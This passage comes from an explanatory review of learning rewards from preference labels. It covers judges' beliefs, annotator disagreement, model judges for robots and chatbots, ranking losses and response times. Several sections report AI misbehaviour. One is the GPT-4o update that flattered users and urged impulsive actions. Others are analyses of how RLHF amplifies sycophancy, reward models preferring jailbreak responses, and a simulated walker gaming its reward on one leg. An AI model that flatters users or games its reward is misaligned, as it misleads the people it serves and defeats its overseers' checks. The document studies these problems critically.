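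The ideal belief is therefore the one whose labels lead to the best policy that training can produce. Dandekar and colleagues prove that, with one-step segments, error-free labels and a policy that follows every label, misjudging an action's value by $\delta$ lowers the return by at most $\delta/(1-\gamma)$. With a discount γ of 0.99, this bound is a hundred times the error, so the guarantee is weak for long tasks.

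They tested the idea on a small grid with a goal and two cliffs. The agent took a random action some fraction of the time. A program labelled 100 random trajectories using an assumed value for that fraction, which was sometimes wrong. The table gives the trained agent's average return.

| Random actions the judge assumes | Actually 0% | Actually 10% | Actually 30% | Actually 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
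| 0% | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

The correct belief gave the best result in three of the four columns. But when the agent acted randomly 10% of the time, a judge who assumed a perfect agent did better than one who held the correct belief. Larger errors in belief didn't always give worse results, so the theory describes the general pattern but not every result.

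To test whether such beliefs affect people, the researchers showed one group of participants a video of a simulated self-driving car driving well, and another group a video of it drifting between lanes and crashing. A third group saw no introductory video. All participants then compared 15 pairs of videos, each showing a faster drive and a more cautious one, both legal.

People who had seen the crashes favoured cautious driving more than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small. If one person is drawn at random from each group, the one who saw the crashes gives the more cautious answers about 65% of the time, counting ties as half. Neither group differed significantly from the group that saw no video. Attention checks removed 113 of 259 participants, and the analysis then included 46 people per group and only the answers they were extremely confident in.

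Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling judges about an agent's known limits and regularly showing them its latest behaviour. They didn't train an agent on the human labels, so they didn't measure how either remedy affects performance. Telling judges about technical limits helps only if they can work out what to realistically expect from the agent. Showing them its latest behaviour could backfire early in training, because their beliefs should ideally match what the finished agent can do, and the current one may still be crashing.

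### One reward model for people who want different things

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines hidden context as anything that affects a label but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the judge's identity. It gives the example of a hypothetical chatbot that advises students on college admissions, where 80% of the users have high incomes and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students.

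Suppose that each high-income student loses 1 point by reading about the grant and each low-income student gains 20. Mentioning the grant produces an average gain of 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2 points, but 80% of the labels go against it. A reward model fitted to all the labels scores mentioning it log 4, or about 1.4, below the alternative. Taking a majority vote on each pair makes this worse, because only about 10% of the labels favour the grant with three randomly chosen judges per pair, and about 6% with five.

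If two equally large groups of judges prefer opposite options, half of the labels favour each option and the reward model learns a reward difference of zero between the two. It would learn the same difference if every judge considered the options equally good.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited labels spread evenly over all pairs, a Bradley-Terry reward model ranks options by Borda count. This is an old voting rule that scores each option by its average chance of beating the others. Suppose 60% of people want a delivery robot to drive fast, with medium speed second and slow last, while 40% rank medium first, slow second and fast last:

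| Speed | Beats fast | Beats medium | Beats slow | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | – | 60% | 60% | 0.6 |
| Medium | 40% | – | 100% | 0.7 |
| Slow | 40% | 0% | – | 0.2 |

The reward model ranks medium speed first, although a majority prefers fast. This may be a sensible compromise, but nobody chose the rule that produced it. The result also depends on which options are in the data, since fast would win without the slow option. People can also manipulate the rule. If the 60% who prefer fast falsely claim to prefer slow to medium, medium's score drops to 0.4 and fast wins.

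The same paper proves that no algorithm can always recover the average benefit from such comparisons, because they don't record how much each person cares. To address this, it proposes a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each response, with a wide range indicating disagreement. The designer can train with a score near the bottom of the range as the reward, which penalises responses that some judges would strongly dislike.

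The test used a dataset in which people judged half the pairs by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. In the table, the jailbreak rate is how often the reward model preferred a harmful response to a safe one on prompts written to trick a chatbot. Helpfulness accuracy is how often its preference matched people's on ordinary prompts.

| Reward model | Jailbreak rate | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|
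| Standard, helpfulness labels only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, harmlessness labels only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, all labels | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Range of scores, using the average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Range of scores, using the low end | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The cautious version nearly halved the standard model's jailbreak rate but lost two points of accuracy. The improvement came from the caution, since predicting a range and using its average did worse than the standard model. The experiment tested only the reward models and didn't train a chatbot on them.

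The remedy treats disputed responses as dangerous, which is reasonable for harmful requests but not for the grant. The grant's lowest score is the −1 from high-income students, so a cautious reward model would still leave the grant out.

A different approach is to train several reward models for different groups. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, published a method in July 2026 that finds the groups from the labels:

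1. A network learns to represent the robot's states and actions from everyone's recordings, without using any labels.
2. The algorithm assigns each user to the group whose reward model best predicts that user's labels.
3. It retrains each group's reward model on its members' labels, and gives other users' labels 5% of the weight so that small groups have enough data.
4. After repeating steps 2 and 3, it trains one policy for each group.

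All 30 users in the experiments were scripts. Each script used its own weighted score of three qualities, such as stability, direction and speed, to mark single segments as good or bad instead of comparing pairs. The same score then measured the simulated user's satisfaction with the final robot.

On a hopping robot, the grouping method generally did better than either a single shared reward model or a separate one for each user when users gave 10 to 50 labels each. The shared model was still best or nearly best for the least satisfied 30% of users. With 500 labels each, separate reward models gave the highest average satisfaction, so grouping is mainly useful when each person provides few labels.

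Grouping also left large inequalities. For a four-legged robot, satisfaction averaged 0.47 on a scale from 0 to 1, but only 0.17 among the least satisfied 30%. The method assumes that a few policies can serve everyone reasonably well, and that the company deploying the robots chooses how many. It also requires a record of who gave each label. Kim and colleagues plan to test it with real people.

### Approval as a label

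Chatbot users can supply labels by rating answers, but a user who likes an answer may not know whether it is correct. Training on these ratings can therefore produce sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users when they need correction.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

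The tests before release had the same weakness. OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and measured, among other things, their thumbs-up ratings, which looked good. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users liked it. User approval had become part of both the training and the test, so the test was unlikely to reveal the problem.

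OpenAI calls this an early assessment and published no figures separating the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes. It responded by adding tests for sycophancy and by allowing concerns about behaviour to block a release even when user ratings are good. An earlier statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Neither statement reports a measured effect of these remedies. Long-term satisfaction is a better label only if people eventually discover that an answer was bad, because otherwise they may stay satisfied with it.

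Later experiments support the idea that people like agreement. In two studies reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic responses 9% higher in quality. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the other participants to say it gave the most useful advice.

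Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared accuracy with approval by giving one language model different instructions. When a simulated user repeatedly argued for wrong answers, the model's final answer was correct 81.9% of the time if the model was told to put accuracy before agreement, 59.6% without special instructions and 8.7% if it was told to agree. In a separate study, 200 people each discussed policy questions with one of the versions. On five-point scales, they rated the version told to prioritize accuracy 0.78 points lower than the one without special instructions for respect, 0.64 lower for satisfaction and 0.52 lower for trust.

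People didn't rate the versions told to agree significantly higher than the ordinary model. The accurate version may also have seemed colder, and the study can't separate the effect of tone from the effect of disagreement. Because the experimenters measured accuracy and ratings on different tasks, the results don't show that people preferred wrong answers.

#### How much of this is in the preference data

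*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same bias in three public datasets of human comparisons. A language model rated how much each response agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often people preferred the more agreeable response than the less agreeable one.

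| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (crowd workers) | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena (users of a public website) | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment (people in five countries) | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement is modest, and some of it is appropriate because the user was right. The serious exception is Chatbot Arena, where people clearly favoured responses that endorsed invalid moral claims, while people in Community Alignment slightly favoured responses that didn't. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that how each project recruited and instructed people explains part of the difference. They recommend more representative judges and reweighting the data where correction matters most, but they didn't train a model to measure the effect. Reweighting also assumes that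 someone can tell which claims are valid.

Sycophancy can come from the prompt as well as from labels. Across 14 models, adding a matching profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points without further training.

A modest bias in the labels can still have a large effect. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, start from the standard result for training that maximises reward while staying close to the original model:

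$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{k\, r(x,y)}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the response, and $k$ sets how strongly training pursues the reward. Suppose a model agrees with a user's false claim 30% of the time, and judges prefer the agreeing response in 55% of comparisons. If nothing else affects the reward, the reward for agreeing is log(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2, higher than the reward for correcting the user. After training with $k = 1$, the model agrees 34% of the time. With $k = 10$, it agrees 76% of the time, even though the judges only slightly preferred agreement.

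Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of responses that agree with false claims. They derive the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing such agreement, and prove that the resulting policy stays as close as possible to the one ordinary training would produce. Applying the penalty requires developers to recognise both a false claim and a response that endorses it. The penalty only prevents an increase, so the model in this example could still agree with false claims 30% of the time.

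## Labels from language and vision-language models

A language model can answer preference queries in place of a person. A vision-language model (VLM), which also accepts images, can compare pictures of what a robot did. Both work from a goal written in ordinary words, so nobody has to write a reward function or watch thousands of clips.

The designer first decides what the model sees. This can be one image per segment, several frames, a text list of the robot's positions and actions or, for chatbots, two complete responses. The designer then gives the model the goal and asks which option achieves it better, and may allow an answer such as "no difference". A program turns the reply into a label, and usually discards the pair if the model didn't choose.

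### RL-VLM-F step by step

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *RL-VLM-F*, used this approach on seven simulated tasks, including balancing a pole, opening a drawer and folding a cloth. Their method is built on PEBBLE:

1. The agent acts, and the algorithm stores an image of every state it reaches.
2. At regular intervals, the algorithm draws random pairs of images. On the robot-arm tasks, it draws 40 pairs every 4,000 steps. Each segment is therefore a single image.
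3. The VLM receives both images and the goal. It describes each image and explains whether they differ in how well they achieve the goal.
4. A second prompt repeats the questions along with the VLM's own answers and asks for one number. The VLM replies 0 if the first image is better, 1 if the second is, and −1 if the text is unsure or finds no difference.
5. The algorithm discards every pair marked −1 and fits the reward model to the rest with the Bradley-Terry loss.
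6. It rescores the agent's stored experience, and the agent goes on training.

The method discards pairs labeled −1, a label that covers both ties and pairs the VLM can't judge. The limit was 20,000 queries on the robot-arm tasks but 500 on cloth folding. For cloth folding, the researchers switched to GPT-4V, which had a usage quota, because Google's Gemini-Pro judged poorly.

The prompts are the same for every task except for the goal. Asking for the preference label straight away, instead of in two stages, lowered performance on three of four tasks. Asking for comparisons also worked better than asking the VLM to score each image from 0 to 1. On the drawer task, the VLM probably scored most images 0, and the reward model learned to output 0 everywhere. A comparison can still rank two images in which the drawer is nearly shut.

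Over five runs per task, RL-VLM-F beat the score-based method and methods that measure how well an image matches a text. It also matched or beat an oracle teacher on every task except cloth folding. But the researchers did more than describe the goal in a sentence. For the robot-arm tasks, they moved the camera to centre the object, started the gripper close to it and made the robot invisible so that the VLM would focus on the object. Because the arm was hidden, the VLM's labels couldn't account for how it moved.

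### A written goal instead of a formula

In Sweep Into, a robot arm has to push a cube into a hole. The oracle's labels come from the benchmark's reward, which includes a term for grasping the cube even though the task doesn't require it. The VLM's goal was only to minimise the distance between the cube and the hole, and its labels produced better agents than the oracle's. Wang, Sun and colleagues suspect that the grasping term made the oracle's labels worse, but they didn't test this by removing the term and recomputing the labels.

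A written goal can also include criteria that are awkward to put in a formula. In one task, the agent has to move a glass of water close to a mark without spilling "too many" droplets. A reward function would need a droplet count and a weight for each droplet, while the VLM's labels depend on its own threshold for "too many". The designer doesn't know what that threshold is, or whether it is the same for every pair.

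The label then depends on what the model can perceive and how it interprets the goal. The Walker robot, for example, earned the maximum reward while walking on one leg. A single mid-stride image of it may look much like two-legged walking, so the model would need several frames to notice the difference. It would also have to prefer two-legged walking, although a goal such as "move forward at a target speed" doesn't mention legs. A model might infer from general knowledge that walking uses both legs, but *RL-VLM-F* has no experiment on gait or style.

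### What agreement with the reward can't detect

Wang, Sun and colleagues checked the VLM's labels against the environment reward. On every task, more labels were right than wrong, and accuracy generally rose with the difference in progress between the two images, as it does with human labels.

This check shows that the VLM roughly recognized what was happening, but, as with human labels, it counts every departure from the reward as an error. Suppose one image from Sweep Into shows the arm grasping the cube far from the hole, and the other shows the cube loose but closer. If the reward's grasping term outweighs its distance term, the check counts the VLM as wrong for choosing the second image. Yet disagreements like this may have made the VLM's labels better than the oracle's.

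The check also misses any quality that the reward leaves out. If one-legged and two-legged walking earn the same reward, a VLM that always favours two-legged walking and one that ignores the number of legs used can have the same measured accuracy. Independent human labels on the same pairs would help distinguish the VLM's mistakes from flaws in the reward.

### PRIMT's two judges

A VLM given still frames can miss how a robot moved, and a language model given coordinates can miss what the robot touched. *PRIMT* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of both from a door-opening task. The VLM couldn't choose between two failed attempts that looked alike, but the language model detected from the coordinates that one gripper had moved steadily towards the handle. In another pair, only one robot opened the door, but the language model concluded that both had.

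PRIMT therefore consults both judges, with GPT-4o in each role:

1. The algorithm picks about 10 to 20 frames from each run, at moments when the robot pauses, moves abruptly or starts a new phase. It also writes out the run's states and actions as text.
2. Each judge answers several times, with the two runs in random order. Every answer includes a label and a confidence between 0 and 1.
3. The majority answer becomes that judge's label. Its confidence is normally the average of two numbers, the share of answers that agree with the majority and the mean confidence of those answers. If four of five answers favour the first run with a mean confidence of 0.9, the result is (0.8 + 0.9)/2 = 0.85.
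4. If the judges agree and at least one is confident, their label stands. If they disagree, the VLM counts for more when the runs look very different, and the language model counts for more when one motion is much jerkier than the other. If neither is confident, the pair counts as undecided and doesn't train the reward model.

The rules in the last step can be partly satisfied, and an optimiser finds the label that violates them least. Giving one model both the frames and the text in a single prompt worked poorly.

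PRIMT produced a larger share of correct labels than RL-VLM-F and a smaller share of undecided ones. RL-VLM-F was given PRIMT's frames and a version of PRIMT's prompt for this comparison, so the single images it originally used don't explain the difference. But a judge can get a larger share of labels right just by leaving fewer pairs undecided, without judging any better. For example, three-quarters of a judge's choices are correct if it gets 60% of pairs right, 20% wrong and leaves 20% undecided, and the same is true if it gets 72% right, 24% wrong and leaves 4% undecided. The two methods also labelled different pairs, because each agent produces its own behaviour and PRIMT adds runs that are easier to judge.

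"Correct" again means that the label matches the environment reward. A smaller test avoided this problem by using human experts' labels for 200 pairs of button-pressing runs. The VLM's accuracy generally rose with how different the runs looked, and the language model's with how much their motions differed. This supports PRIMT's rule for settling disagreements, although the test covered only one simple task and evaluated each model separately.

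PRIMT's agents outperformed agents trained with the other model-based methods on eight tasks and came close to agents trained on oracle labels. On a harder task, in which two robot arms fit a peg into a hole, the final success rate was 64% for PRIMT, 33% for RL-VLM-F and 78% for the oracle. PRIMT also beat the oracle on Sweep Into. Two methods with different prompts have now done so, which makes a flaw in that task's reward more likely.

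### Pairs the model can't decide

PRIMT prepares trajectories before training starts so that the judges have something to compare in the first rounds. A language model writes a plan for the task and turns it into a program that controls the robot. Running the program from different starting positions produces 200 trajectories. Some complete the task, while others get only partway, for example by reaching for a button and missing it. The algorithm doesn't assume that any of them are good, and the judges compare them with the agent's own runs like any other pair. Without these trajectories, judges left more pairs undecided, and agents learned more slowly at first but ended up about as good.

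During training, a language model also makes slightly worse copies of preferred runs, for instance by adding a short hesitation before the robot grasps a cube. If the language-model judge also rates the copy as worse, the pair goes into the training data. Because the two runs are nearly identical, an extra loss term trains the reward model to assign the whole difference in reward to the edited steps. Removing these copies lowered final performance considerably. The same kind of model generates the flaw and checks it, so if it wrongly treats a careful pause as bad, the check will probably miss the mistake.

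*Online Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-augmented Feedback from Large Language Model* (Tu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) presents a different solution, RL-SaLLM-F. According to Wang, Zhao and colleagues, a language model judges text descriptions of trajectories, and when a pair is ambiguous, it writes an improved version of a trajectory, which the algorithm always labels as better. Because this rule settles ambiguous pairs automatically, a low rate of undecided pairs isn't evidence that the model judges well.

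The rule resembles ranking an expert's demonstration above everything the agent does, but here the label favours the "expert" trajectory even if it is impossible, such as one in which a cube moves before the gripper reaches it. RL-SaLLM-F learned slowly at first on robot tasks with many state and action variables, which the PRIMT paper attributes to poor generated trajectories. A fourth option is to have a VLM give the first labels and ask people to judge the uncertain cases, as in *Preference VLM* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2025).

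### Ranking several images at once

A VLM can rank five images in one query, which a person might find tedious. Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, a study from August 2026, tested whether such rankings train better agents than pairs do. They used the Plackett-Luce model, which extends the Bradley-Terry model to rankings. For $K$ segments ranked from best to worst,

$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2 \succ \dots \succ \sigma^K) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \frac{e^{R(\sigma^k)}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{R(\sigma^j)}}$$

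The formula treats a ranking as a series of choices. The judge picks the best of all $K$ segments, then the best of those left, and so on. If the reward model gives three images rewards of 1.0, 0.2 and 0, the first has a 55% chance of being picked first. The second then has a 55% chance of beating the third, so the probability of this ranking is 30%. With two images, the formula is the Bradley-Terry model.

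A simpler option is to split each ranking into pairs and use the ordinary loss. A ranking of five images gives ten pairs, but they aren't independent. If the VLM wrongly puts the worst image first, four of the ten pairs are wrong.

The study used GPT-5.6 Luna, with reasoning turned off, on three robot-arm tasks. After a practice phase, each agent trained for 182 rounds, and in each round the VLM judged four random groups of images. Each group contained three, four or five images for the listwise methods and two for the pairwise ones. The table gives the average final success rate over five runs, with its standard error. The oracle baseline uses the benchmark's own reward.

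| Method | Images per group | Drawer Open | Door Close | Button Press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plackett-Luce | 3 | 74% ± 11 | 40% ± 16 | 22% ± 6 |
| Plackett-Luce | 4 | 86% ± 4 | 48% ± 19 | 41% ± 18 |
| Plackett-Luce | 5 | 81% ± 10 | 54% ± 13 | 26% ± 6 |
| Rankings split into pairs | 3 | 83% ± 3 | 44% ± 19 | 36% ± 13 |
| Rankings split into pairs | 4 | 84% ± 9 | 52% ± 16 | 45% ± 8 |
| Rankings split into pairs | 5 | 89% ± 7 | 47% ± 22 | 7% ± 4 |
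| Pairs, one prompt | 2 | 89% ± 5 | 39% ± 21 | 38% ± 16 |
| RL-VLM-F | 2 | 92% ± 5 | 39% ± 16 | 28% ± 12 |
| Oracle | – | 86% ± 10 | 100% ± 0 | 88% ± 8 |

No difference between the Plackett-Luce model and split rankings was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The abstract emphasises that at least one group size for Plackett-Luce competes with or beats the other methods on each task, but RL-VLM-F was ahead on Drawer Open. Choosing the best of three group sizes also favours Plackett-Luce. If all three sizes were equally good and had the standard errors in the Door Close column, the best would score about 14 points too high on average, and Plackett-Luce leads the pairwise methods on that task by 15 points.

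The lack of a clear gain is surprising, because a ranking of five images can carry almost seven times as much information as a single comparison. One possible reason is that the prompt required a complete ranking "even if differences are subtle". Random images often look alike, so part of each ranking may be arbitrary.

A side experiment on Drawer Open supports this. With one group of three images per round, choosing the images at random gave 27% success, while choosing them from different stages of the task gave 93%. Each figure comes from only three runs, but the difference is much larger than any gap between listwise and pairwise labels.

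Katkuri and colleagues reported task success but not label accuracy, so their results don't show whether poor agents came from bad labels or too few labels. The choice of tasks also favoured the VLM. The researchers tried several environments and camera angles before finding ones that worked, and the VLMs they tested struggled with grasping.

For Button Press, the VLM was prompted to rank images mainly by how much of the button's grey shaft was visible, and to consider the robot's fingertips only to break ties. This prompt is close to a reward function written in prose. It requires no access to the simulator's code, but someone still had to work out what to measure, and the VLM's rankings will not account for anything the prompt leaves out.

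### Model judges for chatbots

AI feedback for language models became prominent in 2022 with Anthropic's constitutional AI, in which a model chose the less harmful of two responses according to a written principle, while humans still labeled helpfulness. In 2023, Google's work on reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) compared models trained on equal numbers of human and AI labels. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) object in *Human or Synthetic?* that such a comparison ignores the difference in price.

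*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) describes pipelines in which several language models answer each prompt, a judge model scores or ranks the answers, and a better and a worse answer become a preference pair. The paper's own version uses a reward model to find answers that probably differ a lot in quality, and sends only those to the judge. It matched or beat earlier methods with as little as one-sixth of the labelled data. As with robots, choosing pairs that are easy to tell apart helps a great deal.

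Another pipeline labels pairs without a judge. It takes one answer from a small model and one from a much larger model of the same family, and marks the larger model's answer as better. Like RL-SaLLM-F's rule, this never produces an undecided pair, and it gives a wrong label whenever the small model answers better. Melikidze and colleagues found that the pipeline's benefits were limited to DPO.

### Position, length and self-preference

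One bias of model judges is position bias, where a judge favours a response because of where it appears in the prompt. This distorts the labels most when the order isn't random.

To counter position bias, Banerjee and colleagues had Qwen-3-32B judge each pair of responses 32 times in random order and used the majority vote. If a judge always picked the first response, its votes would split almost evenly, and the majority would average about 57% of them. The majority actually averaged 92% for chatbot answers and 88% for summaries, so position seldom decided the outcome.

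Repeated votes don't correct biases that stay the same whatever order the responses are shown in. A judge biased towards long answers will choose the longer one 32 times out of 32 and look consistent. The same is true of self-preference, in which a judge favours text written by itself or a similar model.

Banerjee and colleagues found that chatbots trained on synthetic data gave shorter answers than those trained on human data, but a separate model judged the shorter answers better, so a bias toward long answers can't explain the result. For summaries, however, the judging model was instructed to penalise padding and reject any summary longer than the original post. Models trained on synthetic data wrote summaries averaging 92 tokens, compared with 213 for those trained on human data, so the length rule may have helped them.

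The study does not test for self-preference directly, but its design reduces the risk. A model based on Llama wrote the responses, Qwen-3-32B labelled them and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b scored the final models, so no model judged its own text. Training on one model's preferences could still raise another model's scores more than it raises human ratings.

To check the judge that scored the models, two of the paper's authors each compared the same 50 pairs per task. On chatbot answers, they agreed with each other 80% of the time and with the judge 72% and 76% of the time. On summaries, they agreed with each other only 60% of the time and with the judge 78% and 66%. The judge therefore agreed with each person about as often as they agreed with each other, which is a low standard for summaries. With 50 pairs, each figure has a margin of error of roughly 11 to 14 points. The paper has no similar comparison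 with people for the judge that made the labels.

### What a fixed budget buys

In a November 2026 study, Banerjee and colleagues asked whether a developer with a fixed budget should buy human or synthetic preference data. They trained three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on each kind of data, first to imitate the preferred responses and then with DPO. A model's win rate is how often the judge preferred its response to a reference response.

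| | Human data | Synthetic, chatbot answers | Synthetic, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per pair | $1.30 | $0.0102 | $0.0194 |
| Pairs for $100 | 76 | About 9,800 | About 5,200 |
| Pairs for $1,000 | 769 | About 98,000 | About 52,000 |

Nearly all of the cost of the synthetic data came from the 32 votes per pair. For chatbot answers, judging cost $1,053 and writing the conversations cost $16, so one vote per pair would cut the total to about $50.

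At every budget up to $1,000, synthetic data did at least as well as human data. Most of its benefit came from the first few hundred dollars, and spending more could make a model worse. One model's win rate on chatbot answers fell from 88% to 79% at $1,000, as more of its responses broke off mid-sentence. Results with human data improved more slowly as spending rose. With $13,000 of human data, two of the three models beat the best synthetic result on chatbot answers, but none did on summaries. Splitting $13,000 between the two sources was generally worse than using the better one alone.

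The source of the human labels also mattered. In one dataset, preferences are inferred from votes on Reddit comments, and training on it left all three models worse than before. Reddit users upvote jokes and early posts as well as helpful answers, and nobody asked them to judge helpfulness.

These results compare whole datasets, so they can't show how good the labels are on their own. The synthetic pairs contain different prompts and responses from the human ones, and the models also learned to imitate the preferred responses. Better writing in the synthetic data could explain much of its advantage, even if people would have chosen the same winners. Having people and a model label the same pairs would isolate the effect of the labels.

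The conclusion also depends on the price of human work. The $1.30 comes from an earlier project in which crowd workers held conversations with a chatbot, and the study tested prices only from $1.00 to $1.60. Wang, Zhao and colleagues assume $0.05 to $0.10 for a person to compare two robot runs. At $0.10, the 10,000 human pairs would cost $1,000 instead of $13,000, which is within the spending range where synthetic data had already levelled off. A price of $0.10 is probably too low for long chatbot answers, but a developer who already has the responses and only needs someone to choose between them might pay much less than $1.30.

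Wang, Zhao and colleagues report that model labels for a robot task cost $80 to $124 with PRIMT and $57 to $84 with RL-VLM-F, compared with an estimated $1,000 to $2,000 for 20,000 human labels. They also report that PRIMT performs almost as well as human feedback for over 92% less money. However, the "human" agents in that comparison learned from a scripted teacher's oracle labels rather than from people, so the claim combines the estimated price of human labels with the performance of scripted ones.

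## Feedback that says more than which is better

A choice between two segments carries at most one bit of information, however long the judge watches. If "equal" is also an answer, the limit rises to 1.58 bits, which requires all three answers to be equally likely. A judge who errs 10% of the time conveys at most 0.53 bits about which segment is really better. At the 750 labels an hour that Ibarz and colleagues assume, this comes to about 400 bits an hour, which fits their estimate of a few hundred.

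Besides choosing the better segment, people can say how strongly they prefer it, demonstrate the task, provide a rough reward to start from, or explain their choice. Each of these gives the agent more information, but using it requires an assumption about how people produce it, and a wrong assumption can make the agent perform worse than it would with plain labels.

### Strength of preference

The most direct way to record the strength of a preference is to let annotators choose graded answers, such as "slightly better" and "clearly better". A designer can turn these into soft labels, such as (0.75, 0.25) and (0.95, 0.05). The cross-entropy loss is then lowest at a reward gap of log 3, or about 1.1, for "slightly" and log 19, or about 2.9, for "clearly". This restores some of the magnitude that ordinary labels lose and keeps the gaps finite. However, the designer makes up the numbers, and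 annotators may give different answers for preferences of the same strength.

A rating from 1 to 10 can carry up to 3.3 bits and doesn't require a second segment for comparison. The usual loss is the squared difference between the rating and the reward model's total for the segment. This loss works only if people use the scale consistently, and Christiano's group found that people are less consistent when scoring segments than when comparing them.

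Response times take no extra effort from the judge. People tend to answer faster when their preference is strong, but they also differ in speed, and long texts take longer to read. *ResponseRank* therefore uses only the order of the times, and only among similar comparisons:

1. It groups comparisons whose times should be comparable, such as one person's answers about texts of similar length.
2. It ranks the comparisons in each group from the fastest answer to the slowest.
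3. It adds an imaginary comparison with a strength of zero, called the anchor, at the bottom of each ranking.
4. It fits the reward model so that the predicted gaps between winners and losers reproduce the ranking.

The loss comes from the Plackett-Luce formula for rankings, but here the ranked items are comparisons instead of segments. Write $d_k$ for the winner's predicted total minus the loser's in the $k$-th fastest of $K$ comparisons. The probability of the ranking is

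$$P = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \frac{e^{d_k}}{1 + \sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{d_j}}$$

and the loss is −log P. The 1 in the denominator is $e^0$, the anchor's term. With a single comparison, the formula is the Bradley-Terry model, so labels without a response time can go into the same dataset.

Suppose a person answers one question quickly and another slowly, and the reward model predicts a reward gap of 1.5 for one and 0.5 for the other. The loss that uses response times is 0.94 if the larger gap belongs to the quick answer and 1.67 if it belongs to the slow one. The Bradley-Terry loss is 0.68 in both cases because it doesn't depend on response time.

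#### Tests on people's answers

The researchers tested the method on MultiPref, a dataset in which four people judged each pair of chatbot responses. They trained a reward model on one of the four judgments per pair, then scored it on a separate benchmark, RewardBench 2. The table gives averages over 30 runs with 95% confidence intervals.

| Source of the strength ranking | RewardBench 2 score |
|---|---|
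| None (Bradley-Terry) | 52.6% ± 1.0 |
| Random order | 47.7% ± 1.7 |
| Response time | 47.2% ± 2.0 |
| Stated strength ("slight" or "clear") | 53.2% ± 1.2 |
| Agreement among the four judges | 55.6% ± 0.9 |

Response times did no better than a random order, and both did worse than ignoring preference strength. This is partly because the recorded times included writing justifications and answering further questions. They correlated at 0.47 with text length but only −0.08 with agreement among the judges. On held-out pairs from MultiPref itself, even the random order beat the Bradley-Terry loss, by 72.2% to 70.9%, so an improvement there doesn't show that a strength signal is informative.

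Stated preference strength made no significant difference. A third of the comparisons could not be paired with one of a different stated strength, so they contributed only an ordinary preference label.

Agreement clearly helped, letting the method match the Bradley-Terry score with about 30% fewer pairs. But measuring agreement takes four judgements per pair, so using 70% of the pairs takes 2.8 times as many judgements as judging every pair once. A developer with a fixed budget would want to know whether four times as many pairs, each judged once, would do better. Using agreement as a soft label gained only half a point, which was not significant, so the ranking loss did use information that soft labels missed. The ranking loss is also sensitive to errors. When the researchers shuffled half of the strength values, the version with full-length rankings fell below Bradley-Terry, while the version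 with rankings of only two comparisons held up much better.

#### Tests with strength computed from reward

*ResponseRank* also reports experiments on simulated control tasks, which involved no people or response times. A program computed each label from the environment reward and used the difference between the two returns as the strength of the preference. The table shows the agents' average final reward over five runs, with 95% confidence intervals.

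| Task | Bradley-Terry | ResponseRank |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5,084 ± 862 | 5,345 ± 433 |
| Swimmer | 21 ± 33 | 168 ± 202 |
| Walker2d | 2,532 ± 792 | 2,364 ± 1,643 |
| Merging onto a highway | 11.6 ± 0.5 | 12.1 ± 0.3 |

The intervals overlap on every task, even though the strength signal was perfect. At the two higher noise levels, ResponseRank's average on Walker2d fell well below Bradley-Terry's. ResponseRank had a clearer advantage in tests on artificial items, where formulas generated the response times from the true gap in value. It matched Bradley-Terry with 61% to 83% of the data. These experiments estimate how much a good strength signal would help. They don't test whether people's response times provide one, and the MultiPref result is discouraging.

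### Demonstrations and automatic labels

A demonstration can show the agent behaviour it has never produced, which comparisons of its own clips can't do. It also contains far more data than a comparison does. An Atari player who picks one of 18 actions 15 times a second could in principle convey 225,000 bits an hour, although most of those actions are predictable and many reveal little about the goal.

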